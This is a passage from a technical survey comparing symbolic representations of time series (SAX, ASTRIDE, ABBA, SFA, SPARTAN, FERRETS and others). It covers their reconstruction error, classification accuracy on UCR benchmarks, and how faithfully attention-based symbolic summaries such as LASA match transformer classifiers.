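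Combettes and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour classification on 86 datasets from the UCR archive, with words of 5 to 25 letters and alphabets of 4 to 25. They included a faster variant, FASTRIDE, which has SAX's equal segments but ASTRIDE's breakpoints and distance. These are average accuracies for words of 20 letters:

| Alphabet size | SAX | ASTRIDE |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 61% |
| 16 | 62% | 67% |

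ASTRIDE also had a clear advantage with very short words. With five-letter words from a 16-letter alphabet, it reached 57%, while SAX and another variant, 1d-SAX, reached 48%. FASTRIDE did about as well as ASTRIDE throughout, so fitting the segment boundaries to the data did little for classification.

FASTRIDE differs from SAX in both its breakpoints and its distance, so its gain may not come from the breakpoints alone. MINDIST, the distance SAX uses, is zero for 10 of the 16 possible pairs of letters in a four-letter alphabet, but for only 46 of 256 in a sixteen-letter one. If the distance were the main problem, SAX should catch up as the alphabet grows, and its gap to ASTRIDE did shrink from 16 points with four letters to 5 with sixteen. Testing SAX's old breakpoints with the new distance would show how much of the gain comes from the distance, but the experiment did not include this.

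### What survives reconstruction

In a second experiment from the same study, which needs no distance between words, Combettes and colleagues turned series into words using an alphabet of nine letters, rebuilt the series from those words and measured the error. They allowed word lengths that averaged between 4% and 19% of the series length. They dropped any dataset with a series too noisy to compress that far, which left between 44 and 69 datasets.

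SFA, which keeps the slowest waves of a series, had the lowest average reconstruction error, and ASTRIDE came second. FASTRIDE did about as well as SAX. The two differ here only in their breakpoints and heights, so fitting the letters to the data hardly improved the reconstruction, even though every dataset had failed the test of normality. This supports the suspicion that the gain in classification came largely from the new distance. Fitting the segment boundaries did help reconstruction, though it had done little for classification.

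For one 470-reading series from the Beef dataset, with 19 letters per word, the reported distances correspond to a loss of about 21% of the variance for SAX, 25% for SFA and 8% for ASTRIDE. SFA was the best method on average but lost the most of the three on this series, so the ranking depends on whether a series consists of smooth waves or flat stretches with sudden changes.

### Adding the slope

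Another group of methods keeps SAX's equal segments but records more about each one. 1d-SAX fits a straight line to each segment and stores the line's average height and slope in a single symbol. Nine symbols can cover every combination of three heights and three slopes. In the twelve readings, straight lines would cut the loss inside the segments from 7.3% to 2.7% if the symbols recorded the slopes exactly.

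Each 1d-SAX symbol encodes both a height and a slope, so an alphabet of a given size distinguishes fewer heights than it would in plain SAX. For a value from the standard normal distribution, three equally likely levels leave a mean squared error of 0.21 and nine leave about 0.05. If 1d-SAX divides nine symbols into three heights and three slopes, the slopes therefore have to recover roughly 16% of the variance before it does better than plain SAX. Elsworth and Güttel compared the two on 111,889 series from the UCR archive, with nine symbols and equal word lengths, and were somewhat surprised that SAX reconstructed the series better on every distance measure they tried. In the classification test of Combettes and colleagues, 1d-SAX did better than SAX with small alphabets and worse with large ones, though MINDIST may again explain SAX's poor results with few letters.

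Reconstruction error is a poor guide if the user cares about direction. In August and September 2026, Tan and colleagues tried seven symbolic methods in a shape-search system where a language model turns each request into a pattern of letters. The 220 requests, written in plain English, were for days with a certain shape, such as a rapid rise followed by a stable stretch. Tan and colleagues scored the methods by lift, which is the share of correct days a search keeps divided by the share of all days it keeps. A random filter has a lift of 1.

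SAX also had a lift of 1.00. A SAX word has no symbol for "rising", so a pattern for a rise must list sequences of heights that might amount to one, and it either misses many rises or matches far too much. 1d-SAX has symbols for slope and reached 1.42, but it measures slope within one short segment, where noise can outweigh the trend, so a long climb becomes a mixture of rising and falling letters.

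The method that Tan and colleagues propose, TT-SAX, keeps the SAX word and adds a second word for the trend. If $\bar{c}_{i-1}$ and $\bar{c}_{i+1}$ are the averages of the neighbouring segments, the trend of segment $i$ is

$$d_i = \frac{\bar{c}_{i+1} - \bar{c}_{i-1}}{2}$$

For the first and last segments, the change is the difference from their only neighbour. A change of less than 0.10 counts as stable (*s*) and one of more than 0.30 as steep (*R* for a rise, *F* for a fall). Changes in between are marked with a lower-case *r* or *f*. The twelve readings become *RRFF* and *bdca*. The segment with the peak is marked *R*, the second in the string, because the segment after it is still higher than the segment before it.

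TT-SAX had a lift of 2.42. Its words are twice as long as SAX's, but that doesn't explain all of its advantage, because the trend word alone reached 2.03 with the same number of letters as SAX. So for questions about movement, letters for direction preserve more of what matters than letters for height. Letting the language model learn from practice queries raised every score, including SAX's to 1.56 and TT-SAX's to 3.04. However, the requests involve only rises, falls and stable stretches, which suits a method with letters for these. Explaining why a model flagged an unusually high reading would require the heights.

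### Letters for whole movements

ABBA, Elsworth and Güttel's method, has no fixed segments or letters. It starts at the first reading and draws the longest straight line to a later reading that keeps the squared error below a tolerance. The next line starts where the first one ends. With a tolerance of half a standard deviation, ABBA covers the twelve readings with two lines, a rise of 7 over four steps and a fall of 10 over seven, much as many people would describe the curve.

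Each line has a length and an increment, its change in value. ABBA groups similar lines into clusters and gives each cluster a letter. By default, it ignores the lengths when clustering, because Elsworth and Güttel care more about the order of ups and downs than about their exact timing. To rebuild the series, ABBA replaces each letter with a line that has its cluster's average length and increment, then joins the lines end to end.

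Errors accumulate along the chain, since each piece starts wherever the last one ended. They cancel at the end of the series because the deviations from a cluster's average add up to zero. If there are $p$ pieces and the error in a single increment has variance $s^2$, the expected variance of the error after $j$ pieces is about

$$s^2\,\frac{j(p-j)}{p}$$

The typical error in the rebuilt curve is zero at both ends and largest in the middle. This pattern is called a Brownian bridge, which gives the ABBA method its name. Elsworth and Güttel compressed 7,128 temperature readings from a heat exchanger into 123 pieces, using 14 letters. By the Brownian bridge formula, the typical error halfway along such a chain is about 5.5 times that of a single piece. Their rebuilt curve strays far from the original but still rises and falls in the right order. A reader could rely on the string to tell whether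 the temperature was rising or falling, but not how high it was in the middle of the recording.

In the test on 111,889 series, ABBA's results depended on the measure. When Elsworth and Güttel ignored the lengths in clustering and compared readings instant by instant, SAX was more accurate than ABBA, but ABBA was clearly better when they used dynamic time warping, which allows for small shifts in time. *An efficient aggregation method for the symbolic representation of temporal data* (2022) introduced fABBA, a faster version, and repeated the test with more of the archive. This time the clustering in ABBA took lengths into account, and ABBA and fABBA beat SAX and 1d-SAX on all four distances.

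Combettes and colleagues judged ABBA less favourably. In their experiment, it produced the most extreme errors of all the methods and lost about 72% of the variance on the Beef series. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the studies summarise their results. The two ABBA papers plot the share of series on which each method comes close to the best one, so a very large error counts for little more than a moderate one. Combettes and colleagues report averages, which a few very large errors can dominate. These errors matter when explaining individual decisions, because a patient whose trace ABBA badly distorts will get a misleading explanation.

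### One dictionary or many

A more basic problem with ABBA as a vocabulary is that its letters change meaning between series. It forms its clusters separately for each series, and *a* stands for the most common kind of piece in that series. *a* might be a steep rise in one heartbeat and a gentle fall in the next. The statement "abnormal beats contain *ab*" therefore has no fixed meaning, and a count of *ab* across a dataset would add up unrelated shapes. SAX letters at least have the same ranges in every normalised series. ABBA's letters also have no order, so a reader who has learned *a* and *c* can't guess what *b* means.

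The separate dictionaries also cancel much of the storage saving. For 120 series from the Meat dataset, with ten-letter words and a nine-letter alphabet, Combettes and colleagues calculate that SAX needs 4,380 bits, ASTRIDE 5,020 and ABBA 142,044. The dictionaries take up nearly all of ABBA's total. Comparisons that give each method the same number of letters per word leave out this extra storage.

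Later work addresses both problems. Carson, Chen and Kang (2024), in *Quantized symbolic time series approximation*, shrink the dictionaries by storing each cluster's length and increment as small integers. They acknowledge that ABBA and fABBA can't give several series a consistent set of symbols. *Parallel Two-Stage Approach for Joint Symbolic Approximation of Time Series* (2024) aims to use a single set for all series and to divide the work among many processors. Each symbol then has to represent pieces from the whole dataset, so it will usually fit any one series less closely than a symbol made for that series alone. The looser fit is worth accepting in an explanation, because its symbols need to mean the same thing in every case.

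The user still has to choose the tolerance. *STaT* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs fABBA three times on each series, with tolerances of 0.01, 0.10 and 0.50, instead of choosing one. A forecasting model can use all three strings at once, but a person would have to read each of them.

### Comparisons at equal storage

Most variants of SAX use more symbols per segment or a larger alphabet. ESAX, for example, stores the minimum, average and maximum of each segment, so it would have recorded the swing from 15 to −5 that SAX missed, but its words are three times as long. Elsworth and Güttel pointed out in 2020 that nobody knew whether such variants would beat SAX if SAX used the extra symbols for shorter segments.

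*SAIL* (Yang and Paparrizos, 2025) compared seven established methods on more than 100 datasets. Every method had the same storage and, for nearest-neighbour classification, the same way of measuring distance between words, which removes the confusion in the ASTRIDE experiment. None of the SAX variants tested, which included ESAX and 1d-SAX but not ASTRIDE or ABBA, did better than SAX itself. SFA was the only established method that consistently beat SAX. The comparison covered classification, clustering, anomaly detection and the tightness of the distance bound, so it complements the reconstruction tests.

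An eighth method, SPARTAN, did better than all seven. Yang and Paparrizos developed it themselves, so independent tests would be welcome, but the idea behind it is sound. SPARTAN finds the main ways the series in a dataset differ and records how strongly each of these patterns is present in each series. It gives more bits to the patterns that account for more of the variance. In one illustration, the first pattern gets eight bits, which allow an alphabet of 256 letters at its position in the word, and the fourth gets two bits, which allow four letters.

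SFA and SPARTAN both preserve more of the signal than SAX because they compute each letter from the whole series instead of one segment. This also makes their letters harder to read.

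## How much accuracy do symbolic classifiers give up?

A classifier needs only the information that separates the classes, so a word that fits a series badly may still be enough to label it correctly.

Averaging can even make classes easier to tell apart. Suppose two classes have true curves of twelve readings that are 1 apart everywhere, with the first class higher in the first half and lower in the second, and every reading has random noise with a variance of 1. The expected squared distance is then 24 between two series of the same class and 36 between series of different classes. Averaging every three readings and scaling the distance by the segment length, as MINDIST does, reduces the noise's contribution to 8 but leaves the true difference's contribution at 12. The two squared distances become 8 and 20, so their ratio rises from 1.5 to 2.5. Averaging helped on CBF, the dataset of simulated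 shapes, for the same reason. Letters remove still more noise, because an average can vary within its letter's range without changing the word.

SAX computes its letters from the original numbers, so the best possible classifier for the letters can't beat the best possible one for the numbers. Letters help in practice because real classifiers learn from limited examples and can mistake noise for a pattern. Training sets in this field are often small. Of the 85 datasets that Bagnall and colleagues used in their 2016 "bake off", twenty have 50 training series or fewer.

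Counting words also makes a classifier tolerant of shifts in time. In ToeSegmentation1, a dataset from the bake off, each series tracks a toe while someone walks normally or abnormally. The strides vary in number and don't line up between recordings. Nearest-neighbour classification on the raw values was right 61% of the time, and dynamic time warping raised that to 72%. A bag of SAX patterns reached 93%. The best method, at 95%, was the shapelet transform, which measures how closely a series matches selected short stretches of curve.

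### When the class depends on what the letters discard

Symbolic classifiers lose accuracy when the class depends on the level of the readings. SAX normalises each window, so a heater that switches on and off at 1 kilowatt gets the same words as one that does so at 2 kilowatts. *FERRETS* (Guillaume, 2026) describes a classifier that compensates with an extra "level word", which records which of 16 bands contains the window's mean and does the same for its standard deviation. Without the level word, average accuracy fell on all three collections of datasets tested, mostly on series longer than 700 readings, though most of the drops were too small to be statistically significant. Benchmarks probably understate this loss. Bagnall and colleagues normalised every series before testing, so none of the methods they compared could use the level.

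Exact timing can matter too. Bagnall and colleagues included seven datasets of spectra, in which a position on the axis stands for a wavelength and hardly ever shifts. Ordinary classifiers that treat each reading as a separate input were the most accurate on all seven. On ItalyPowerDemand, whose series have only 24 readings, BOSS came 35th of 37 classifiers, with an accuracy of 87% against 97% for the best of the leading methods. A sliding window can take few positions in such a short series, and BOSS doesn't record them anyway.

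A brief event that occurs only once is a problem for classifiers that count words. Each series in the LargeKitchenAppliances dataset records a day's electricity use by a washing machine, a tumble dryer or a dishwasher. BOSS reached 84% accuracy, well above the roughly 60% of ordinary classifiers, but the shapelet transform reached 93%. Bagnall and colleagues' explanation is that words lose fine detail and that the shapes that distinguish these appliances occur only once, so a count of repeated patterns doesn't capture them well.

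### An early test on eight datasets

Song, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Studies on Symbolic Aggregation Approximation Under Statistical Perspectives for Knowledge Discovery*, ran nearest-neighbour classification on both bags of SAX words and the original series to compare them. They used seven datasets from the UCR archive and an eighth of recordings from 556 hospital patients. The table includes the information embedding cost (IEC), a score they devised in the hope of judging in advance whether SAX suits a dataset.

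| Dataset | IEC of SAX | Error with SAX bags | Error on raw series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adiac | 0.096 | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| OliveOil | 0.119 | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| Coffee | 0.126 | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| Clinical ECG | 0.192 | 17.3% | 54.5% |
| ECG200 | 0.259 | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| Beef | 0.416 | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Lightning2 | 0.444 | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| Lightning7 | 0.496 | 39.7% | 37.0% |

SAX did better on four datasets and worse on the other four. With SAX, the error doubled on ECG200 and fell by more than two thirds on the clinical recordings.

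The IEC combines two quantities, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{IEC} = \frac{D}{1 + L}$$

$L$ is the reconstruction error. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much encoding changes the distribution of values. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of values in bin $i$ under the two distributions, the divergence is $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$. A low IEC is supposed to be good, and Song and colleagues suggest that SAX is likely to beat the raw series when the IEC is below 0.2.

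That threshold splits the table perfectly, but Song and colleagues chose it after seeing the same eight results. Oddly, losing more of the signal improves the score, because reconstruction error is in the formula's denominator. With $D$ at 0.4, the IEC is 0.4 if nothing is lost and 0.2 if the loss is at its maximum. Song and colleagues reason that if the spread of values survives while much else disappears, the discarded part was mostly noise. But the formula doesn't use class labels, so it can't distinguish noise from a dip that identifies a class.

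They also fitted a curve that predicts the ratio of the SAX error to the raw error from the IEC, written $x$:

$$\frac{\mathrm{error}_{\mathrm{SAX}}}{\mathrm{error}_{\mathrm{raw}}} \approx 9.45x - 14.98x^2$$

They report that the curve explains 93% of the variation, but it has no constant term, and the 93% is measured around zero instead of around the average ratio. Measured around the average, the curve explains about 52% of the variation in the seven archive datasets. The published coefficients also match a fit to those seven datasets without the clinical recordings. For the clinical recordings, the curve predicts 26% more errors with SAX, but SAX made 68% fewer.

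The error rates are an unreliable comparison of SAX with the raw series. SAX had three settings to adjust for each dataset (window length, word length and alphabet size), while the raw series had none. On Coffee, SAX made only four fewer mistakes on 28 test series. Bagnall and colleagues report that the archive's Coffee data were not normalised at the time, and that normalising them cut the error of dynamic time warping from 17.9% to zero. SAX normalises as standard, so its advantage on Coffee may come entirely from that step and not from the letters. A formatting mistake in ECG200 could have favoured the raw series, because it let the sum of the squared readings separate the classes perfectly, and SAX would erase that clue. The gain on the clinical recordings is too large to come from a few cases, but the 54.5% error on the raw recordings suggests that point-by-point comparison suits them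 poorly.

### Results on the large benchmarks

When a small dataset has only one fixed split into training and test series, large differences in accuracy can arise by chance. Bagnall and colleagues report that rounding the data to six decimal places instead of eight changed one method's accuracy by as much as 6% on some datasets. In the bake off they therefore split each of the 85 datasets in 100 ways. They tuned each method on the training series alone and rewrote all 18 classifiers in one programming framework. Le Nguyen and colleagues later compared Mr-SEQL with other methods on the same datasets, using only the archive's own split. The table shows each classifier's average accuracy minus that of nearest-neighbour classification with tuned dynamic time warping, in percentage points.

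| Classifier | 2016 bake off | Le Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of patterns (SAX) | −3.1 | |
| SAX-VSM (SAX) | −3.3 | −1.8 |
| BOSS (SFA) | +5.7 | +5.4 |
| WEASEL (SFA) | | +7.3 |
| Mr-SEQL (SAX and SFA) | | +7.9 |
| COTE | +8.1 | +7.8 |
| HIVE-COTE | | +8.7 |

In 2016, classifiers using plain bags of SAX words were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the best classifier, COTE, which combines the votes of 35 classifiers built on several representations of the series. They were also less accurate than a much older baseline. Within four years, a linear model on symbolic words was within a percentage point of HIVE-COTE, COTE's larger successor, and the difference was not statistically significant.

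The paper that introduced SAX-VSM reported higher accuracy. Bagnall and colleagues could not reproduce those results, and after corresponding with the method's author they concluded that the settings had apparently been chosen on the test data. On the Beef dataset, the published error was 3.3%, compared with 46.6% for the SAX bags of Song and colleagues.

Middlehurst, Schäfer and Bagnall (2023), in *Bake off redux*, repeated the comparison on 112 datasets. They also added 30 new ones, because researchers had used the old ones so often that new methods might be unintentionally fitted to them. MultiRocket-Hydra, which passes many small filters over the series, and HIVE-COTE 2 performed best on both sets. Neither is readable, although one of HIVE-COTE 2's component classifiers is based on symbolic words.

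The following year, Spinnato and colleagues tested BORF, the bag of SAX words with adjustable gaps, on 158 datasets. Its average accuracy was 80%, about 4 points below MultiRocket-Hydra and 4 above Mr-SEQL. The median differences were 2 points and 1 point. A plain bag of patterns was on average 44 points behind BORF and 36 behind nearest-neighbour classification with dynamic time warping. In the bake off, where Bagnall and colleagues tuned the bags for each dataset, the gap to dynamic time warping was only 3 points. Spinnato and colleagues used default or previously published settings for the rival methods, and some runs may have failed, so the 44-point gap is a poor estimate of how much accuracy SAX loses.

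Guillaume's FERRETS, from November 2026, is the most accurate word-based system yet tested on the 112 datasets. Its accuracy, averaged over 30 splits of the data, was 0.8 points below MultiRocket-Hydra's, 1.5 points below HIVE-COTE 2's, and level with that of MiniRocket, the filter-based classifier that did well on ECG200. FERRETS was significantly more accurate than BORF. MultiRocket-Hydra took about 25 times as long as FERRETS to train and predict. On 65 datasets where each case has several simultaneous signals, Guillaume found no significant difference between FERRETS and either MultiRocket-Hydra or HIVE-COTE 2.

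FERRETS did worse on the largest datasets. On those with at least 100,000 series, it was 5.4 points behind QUANT, a method that summarises stretches of the series by their quantiles. This is roughly consistent with the idea that discarding detail mainly helps classifiers with few training examples. The evidence is weak, though, because only a few datasets are that large, and FERRETS has to use a less accurate training procedure on them to save memory.

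### How much of the loss comes from the letters?

BOSS beat the bag of patterns by almost 9 points in the bake off, which puzzled Bagnall and colleagues because both methods count words and look for the nearest neighbour. They found four differences between the two and undid them in BOSS one at a time. Using the single best version instead of a vote among many lowered accuracy by over 5 points. Replacing the Fourier coefficients with SAX's segment averages also lowered it by over 5 points, and replacing BOSS's own distance with the Euclidean distance lowered it by 3. Assigning letters with fixed breakpoints instead of ones fitted to the data did the least harm. These losses add up to more than the gap, so the effects of the differences must partly overlap. At least two of the four differences, the vote and the distance, concern the classifier.

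Le Nguyen and colleagues' results suggest that the choice between SAX and SFA matters less when the classifier is good. They ranked eight versions of their method on every dataset, with 1 as the best rank. Averaging their published ranks over all 85 datasets gives:

| Words used | Average rank |
|---|---|
| SAX, one window length | 6.9 |
| SFA, one window length | 6.6 |
| SAX, many window lengths | 3.6 |
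| SFA, many window lengths | 3.3 |
| Both, many window lengths | 2.3 |

Switching from SAX to SFA gains 0.3 places, while adding window lengths gains more than 3. For SAX, about a third of the improvement from adding window lengths comes from a second linear model, which the versions with many window lengths also apply to the chosen features. BOSS needs whole words to match and Mr-SEQL does not, which may be why segment averages hurt BOSS much more.

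SAX accuracy on a single dataset also varies widely with the method built on the letters. The task in *Adiac* is to identify 37 species of algae from their outlines. The SAX method in *A Regime-Aware Fusion Framework for Time Series Classification* (2025) reached 19.5% accuracy on this dataset, while the tuned bags of Song and colleagues reached 61.7%. The 2025 paper reports 75.4% for SFA and 85.5% for ROCKET, the forerunner of MiniRocket. On CBF, a much easier dataset, it reports 97.0% for SAX, 99.4% for SFA and 100% for ROCKET.

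Even the choice of classifier in the final step can change accuracy by several points. When Guillaume replaced the ridge classifier in FERRETS with logistic regression, another linear model, accuracy fell by 4.2 points with the words unchanged. He also compared FERRETS with five foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on huge collections of time series. The best of them, MantisV2, was 1.7 points behind FERRETS. But he kept the networks frozen and used logistic regression to classify their outputs, so FERRETS's lead may come from the ridge classifier rather than from the words.

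None of these experiments tests the same classifier once on the letters and once on the segment averages behind them, so none isolates how much accuracy is lost by converting the averages to letters.

### Accuracy requires many words

BORF uses an alphabet of only three letters, and its words are normally two, four or eight letters long. Spinnato and colleagues tested how vocabulary size affects BORF by restricting or extending these word lengths on 42 datasets. With the normal lengths, the median accuracy was 82.0%.

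| Word lengths | Possible words for each kind of window | Change in median accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | −18.5 points |
| 2 and 4 | 90 | −5.0 points |
| 2, 4 and 8 | 6,651 | none |
| 2, 4, 8 and 16 | about 43 million | +0.3 points |

A person could learn nine words in a few minutes, but a classifier limited to those words loses more accuracy than most improvements of the past decade have gained. Limiting BORF to windows of four or eight readings lowered its accuracy by 4.3 points. Allowing windows of up to 32 readings recovered nearly all of that loss, so leaving out the longest windows reduces accuracy only slightly, at least on these datasets, many of which have short series.

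FERRETS takes the trade-off further. It uses two letters and eight-letter words, so each dictionary has only 256 possible words. In half of the dictionaries, on average, the letters are easy to explain because each records whether a segment is above or below the average of its window. The other half use Fourier coefficients. But FERRETS draws up to 100 dictionaries for the series and another 100 for its changes from one reading to the next, each with its own window length and spacing. With the level words, this allows up to 102,400 features. A typical dataset used about 45,000, each with a weight. Halving the number of dictionaries or shortening the words significantly lowered accuracy, while doubling the number of dictionaries did not improve it.

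Two older ways of adjusting word counts also each made FERRETS significantly less accurate on the UCR datasets: counting a run of identical words only once, and giving less weight to words that occur in many series. SAX-VSM does something close to the second to keep its lists short.

A classifier that uses only SAX can still do well. On six datasets of electrical devices, the SAX-only version of Mr-SEQL ranked higher than the version that also used SFA. Le Nguyen and colleagues also tested the SAX-only version on 598 jumps by ten people wearing a motion sensor on one foot. Some jumps were correct, and in others the person bent their legs in the air or stumbled on landing. With recordings trimmed to the jump and resampled to equal length, it trained on seven people and misclassified five of roughly 180 jumps by the other three, compared with three for WEASEL and twelve for a deep neural network.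 It used about 22 window lengths on these recordings, with sixteen-letter words in each. On the untrimmed recordings, its error rate was 12.3%, the lowest of the methods that could process them. An expert in jumping technique found the result useful because it highlighted the parts of the curve where a stumble or bent legs showed up.

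## Does the symbolic account match the original model's decisions?

The ten invented heartbeats in the opening section showed that two equally accurate models can give the same heartbeat different labels, which lowers fidelity. Experiments with real time series show how often this happens when one model works on letters.

### Numbers against letters

Schwenke and Atzmueller trained pairs of transformers, one on the original readings and one on letters. They tested six configurations, combining alphabets of three or five letters with three network sizes, on datasets from the UCR archive with series of at most 500 readings. They abandoned any run that took longer than a day and ended up with 170 runs on 37 datasets. Each run repeated the training five times on different selections of the data.

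Ordinary SAX averages readings before assigning letters, but the paper describes no averaging step. Every reading gets its own letter, so any performance the networks lost came from the conversion to letters alone. The paper also takes the breakpoints from a uniform distribution instead of the normal curve.

| Runs | Accuracy on numbers | Accuracy on letters | Agreement, three letters | Agreement, five letters |
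|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 | 63.9% | 62.6% | 64.4% | 67.6% |
| 38 in which the letter network exceeded 75% | 78.8% | 84.5% | 72.2% | 78.9% |

Over all runs, the letter network was 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the original network, but the two agreed on only 65.9% of the test cases. In one configuration with five letters, the letter network was more accurate (65.4% against 63.7%), but they still agreed on only 68.4%. Schwenke and Atzmueller conclude that the letters keep most of the important information but change which features the network relies on.

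Many of these networks performed poorly. Schwenke and Atzmueller used the same few designs for every dataset and attribute the low scores to the lack of tuning. The 38 better runs are more informative, but Schwenke and Atzmueller selected them by the accuracy of the letter network, which favours the letters in any comparison with the numbers. In this group, the accuracy of the networks trained on numbers also varied more than twice as much from run to run. This suggests that some of them failed to train, and such networks would disagree with a good one whatever their input.

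### How much would retraining change by itself?

Training a neural network involves chance, starting with the random values of its weights. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same numbers, will therefore disagree on some cases. To find out how much disagreement the letters cause, a study needs this baseline:

$$\text{loss due to letters} = F_{\text{numbers, numbers}} - F_{\text{numbers, letters}}$$

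Here $F$ is the agreement between two separately trained networks, and the subscripts give their inputs. Schwenke and Atzmueller measured only the second term, because each repetition of their experiment had just one network trained on the numbers and no second one to compare it with. The 34% disagreement therefore can't all be attributed to the letters.

Another part of the same study offers a rough substitute. Schwenke and Atzmueller removed some of the letters from each series and trained a new transformer on the rest. In the mildest setting, they removed about 6% of the letters on average. In the 38 better runs, the new network agreed with the old letter network on 87.7% of the test cases, so about 12% of the labels changed even though the input was almost the same.

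In those 38 runs, the networks trained on numbers and those trained on letters disagreed on about 23% of cases, weighting each alphabet by its number of runs. Retraining might therefore account for roughly half of the disagreement. This loose estimate could be too high because the 12% includes some effect of the missing letters, which lowered accuracy by about two points. It could also be too low because the 23% includes networks that had failed to learn from the numbers.

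Attention weights also changed between trainings, so an explanation drawn from them depends partly on which training run produced the network. Schwenke and Atzmueller combined each network's attention into one matrix per series and measured the distances between matrices. In the better runs, matrices for the same series in two separately trained networks were about as far apart as matrices for two different series of the same class in one network (3.86 and 3.75 when they added up the weights). Over all runs, matrices for the same series in two networks were farther apart than matrices for two series of different classes in one network (2.61 against 2.47).

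Switching to a different kind of classifier changed more predicted labels than switching the input from numbers to letters. Schwenke and Atzmueller also trained a classifier on shapelets, short stretches of curve that help tell the classes apart. This classifier was trained on the same numbers as the original transformer and agreed with it on 62.0% of test cases over all runs, while the transformer trained on letters agreed with the original on 65.9%.

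The shapelet classifier also shows more clearly how much accuracy is lost by replacing numbers with letters. Its accuracy was 79.0% on the numbers, 73.8% with five letters and 71.3% with three. Every reading had its own letter, so averaging did not contribute to these losses of about 5 and 8 points. The transformers may have lost only 1.3 points because many of them had learned little that could be lost in the conversion to letters.

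A researcher could also avoid retraining by rebuilding each series from its letters, giving it to the original network and counting how many labels change. But the rebuilt series are made of flat steps, and if the network was trained on smooth curves, some labels would change more because the input is unfamiliar than because information is missing.

### Removing letters that get little attention

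The removal experiment uses Local Attention-based Symbolic Abstraction (LASA), a method meant to simplify a series for human readers by keeping only the letters to which the transformer assigns high attention.

For a series of $n$ letters, each attention computation in the network produces an $n \times n$ matrix of weights. LASA merges all the matrices into one by taking either the maximum or the sum at each position, then reduces that matrix to one score per letter in the same way. If $\bar{A}$ is the average score, the method sets two thresholds:

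$$t_1 = \frac{\bar{A}}{s_1}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar{A}}{s_2}$$

LASA keeps letters with scores above $t_1$. It reduces each run of letters scoring between $t_2$ and $t_1$ to the run's median, placed at the run's centre. It removes letters with scores below $t_2$ and fills the gaps with straight lines. With $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 1.2$, for example, LASA keeps every letter with an above-average score and removes those below 83% of the average. A variant uses the maximum score instead of the average. Users are meant to adjust $s_1$ and $s_2$ for each dataset, but the experiment used the same few settings throughout.

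The table gives results for the 38 better runs. Agreement is with the transformer trained on the full string of letters.

| Thresholds based on | $s_1$, $s_2$ | Scores combined by | Letters removed | Accuracy lost | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 1.8, −1 | Sums | 6% | 2.2 points | 87.7% |
| Average | 1, 1.2 | Sums | 48% | 7.1 points | 81.6% |
| Average | 1, 1.2 | Maxima | 56% | 11.1 points | 76.8% |
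| Maximum | 2, 3 | Maxima | 58% | 16.6 points | 71.7% |
| Average | 0.8, 1.5 | Maxima | 70% | 10.2 points | 77.1% |
| Average | 0.8, 1.5 | Sums | 92% | 26.6 points | 62.1% |

(The −1 sets the lower threshold below zero, so the method drops no letters outright and only merges them.)

Removing almost half of the letters changed about 6% more labels than the mildest setting did. Removing 70% in one way did less damage than removing 58% in another, so which letters are removed matters as well as how many.

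Schwenke and Atzmueller emphasise a more favourable result, that removing over 96% of the data lowered accuracy by an average of 12.6 points across all 170 runs. That average includes the letter networks outside the better group, whose accuracy averaged about 56% and so had much less room to fall.

The experiment does not show that attention finds the letters that matter, because it has no comparison with letters removed at random. Neighbouring readings in a time series are usually similar, so a straight line can restore much of what any removal takes out, and random removal might have done nearly as well. The experiment also trains a new network on the reduced series. This tests whether the remaining data can separate the classes, but the new network may do so using evidence that the original one did not use.

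The study also corrects an earlier result from smaller tests, a correlation of −0.95 between the share of points removed and several complexity scores. On the 37 datasets, the average correlation between the share of points removed and the fall in complexity ranged from −0.08 to 0.61, depending on the score and the thresholds. By two of the five scores, the shortened series were usually more complex than the original numbers. One of these two scores measures the length of the plotted line, which jumps between letters can increase.

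Schwenke and Atzmueller also hoped to find simpler shapelets in the shortened series, but the shapelet classifier's accuracy fell sharply, even when they had removed few letters. They aren't sure why. They may have given the search too little computing time, or the remaining information may be in a form that a transformer can use but the shapelet search can't. The second explanation would be a problem for human readers, because people who compare curves by eye also look for shapes.

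### A table that stands in for the transformer

LASA simplifies one series at a time. For a view of the whole model, Schwenke and Atzmueller collect the attention weights of all training series in the table that the opening section described, which they call a Global Coherence Representation. In the simplest version, $P^c_i(v)$ records how much attention the letter $v$ received at position $i$ in series of class $c$. A new series $X$ with letters $x_1, \dots, x_n$ gets a score for each class,

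$$S^c(X) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} P^c_i(x_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_v P^c_i(v)}$$

and the table assigns the class with the highest score. A series scores 1 if it has the most strongly attended letter at every position. The most detailed version stores a value for every pair of letters at every pair of positions. With five letters and 100 readings, that makes 250,000 values for each class. A program can draw them as a grid of shaded squares, but nobody could check them one by one.

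To imitate the transformer, Schwenke and Atzmueller sorted the training series by the transformer's labels instead of the true ones. In the 38 better runs, the resulting tables agreed with the transformer on 86% of test cases, or 88% when they picked the best version of the table for each dataset. Shapelet classifiers trained on the same labels agreed on between 82% and 85%. On the training series, the shapelet classifiers had matched the transformer almost perfectly and the tables had matched it on about 93%, so the tables' agreement fell less on new cases. But the comparison favours the tables, because Schwenke and Atzmueller could choose from many versions of the table and only a few of the shapelet classifier.

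These figures are for imitating a transformer that already works on letters. Using such a table to explain a network trained on numbers adds another source of error. When Schwenke and Atzmueller built tables from the true labels and chose the best version for each dataset, the tables' predictions matched those of the network trained on letters in 84.5% of test cases, and those of the network trained on numbers in 75.2%.

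The score also helps identify cases where the tables may not match the transformer. Over all runs, with attention combined by sums, the tables matched it in 88% of cases, rising to 94% among the half with the most certain scores and 98% among the most certain tenth. A program could show the explanation only when the score is high, but it would then often leave unclear cases unexplained, and these may be the ones a doctor most wants explained.

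Some decisions don't fit into such a table. Schwenke and Atzmueller invented a task in which each series consists of ten zeros and ones, and the label is the number of ones. The transformer reached over 98% accuracy and the table 31%, so the two could have agreed on no more than about a third of the series. When the training set contained every possible series, the table's accuracy fell to 25%.

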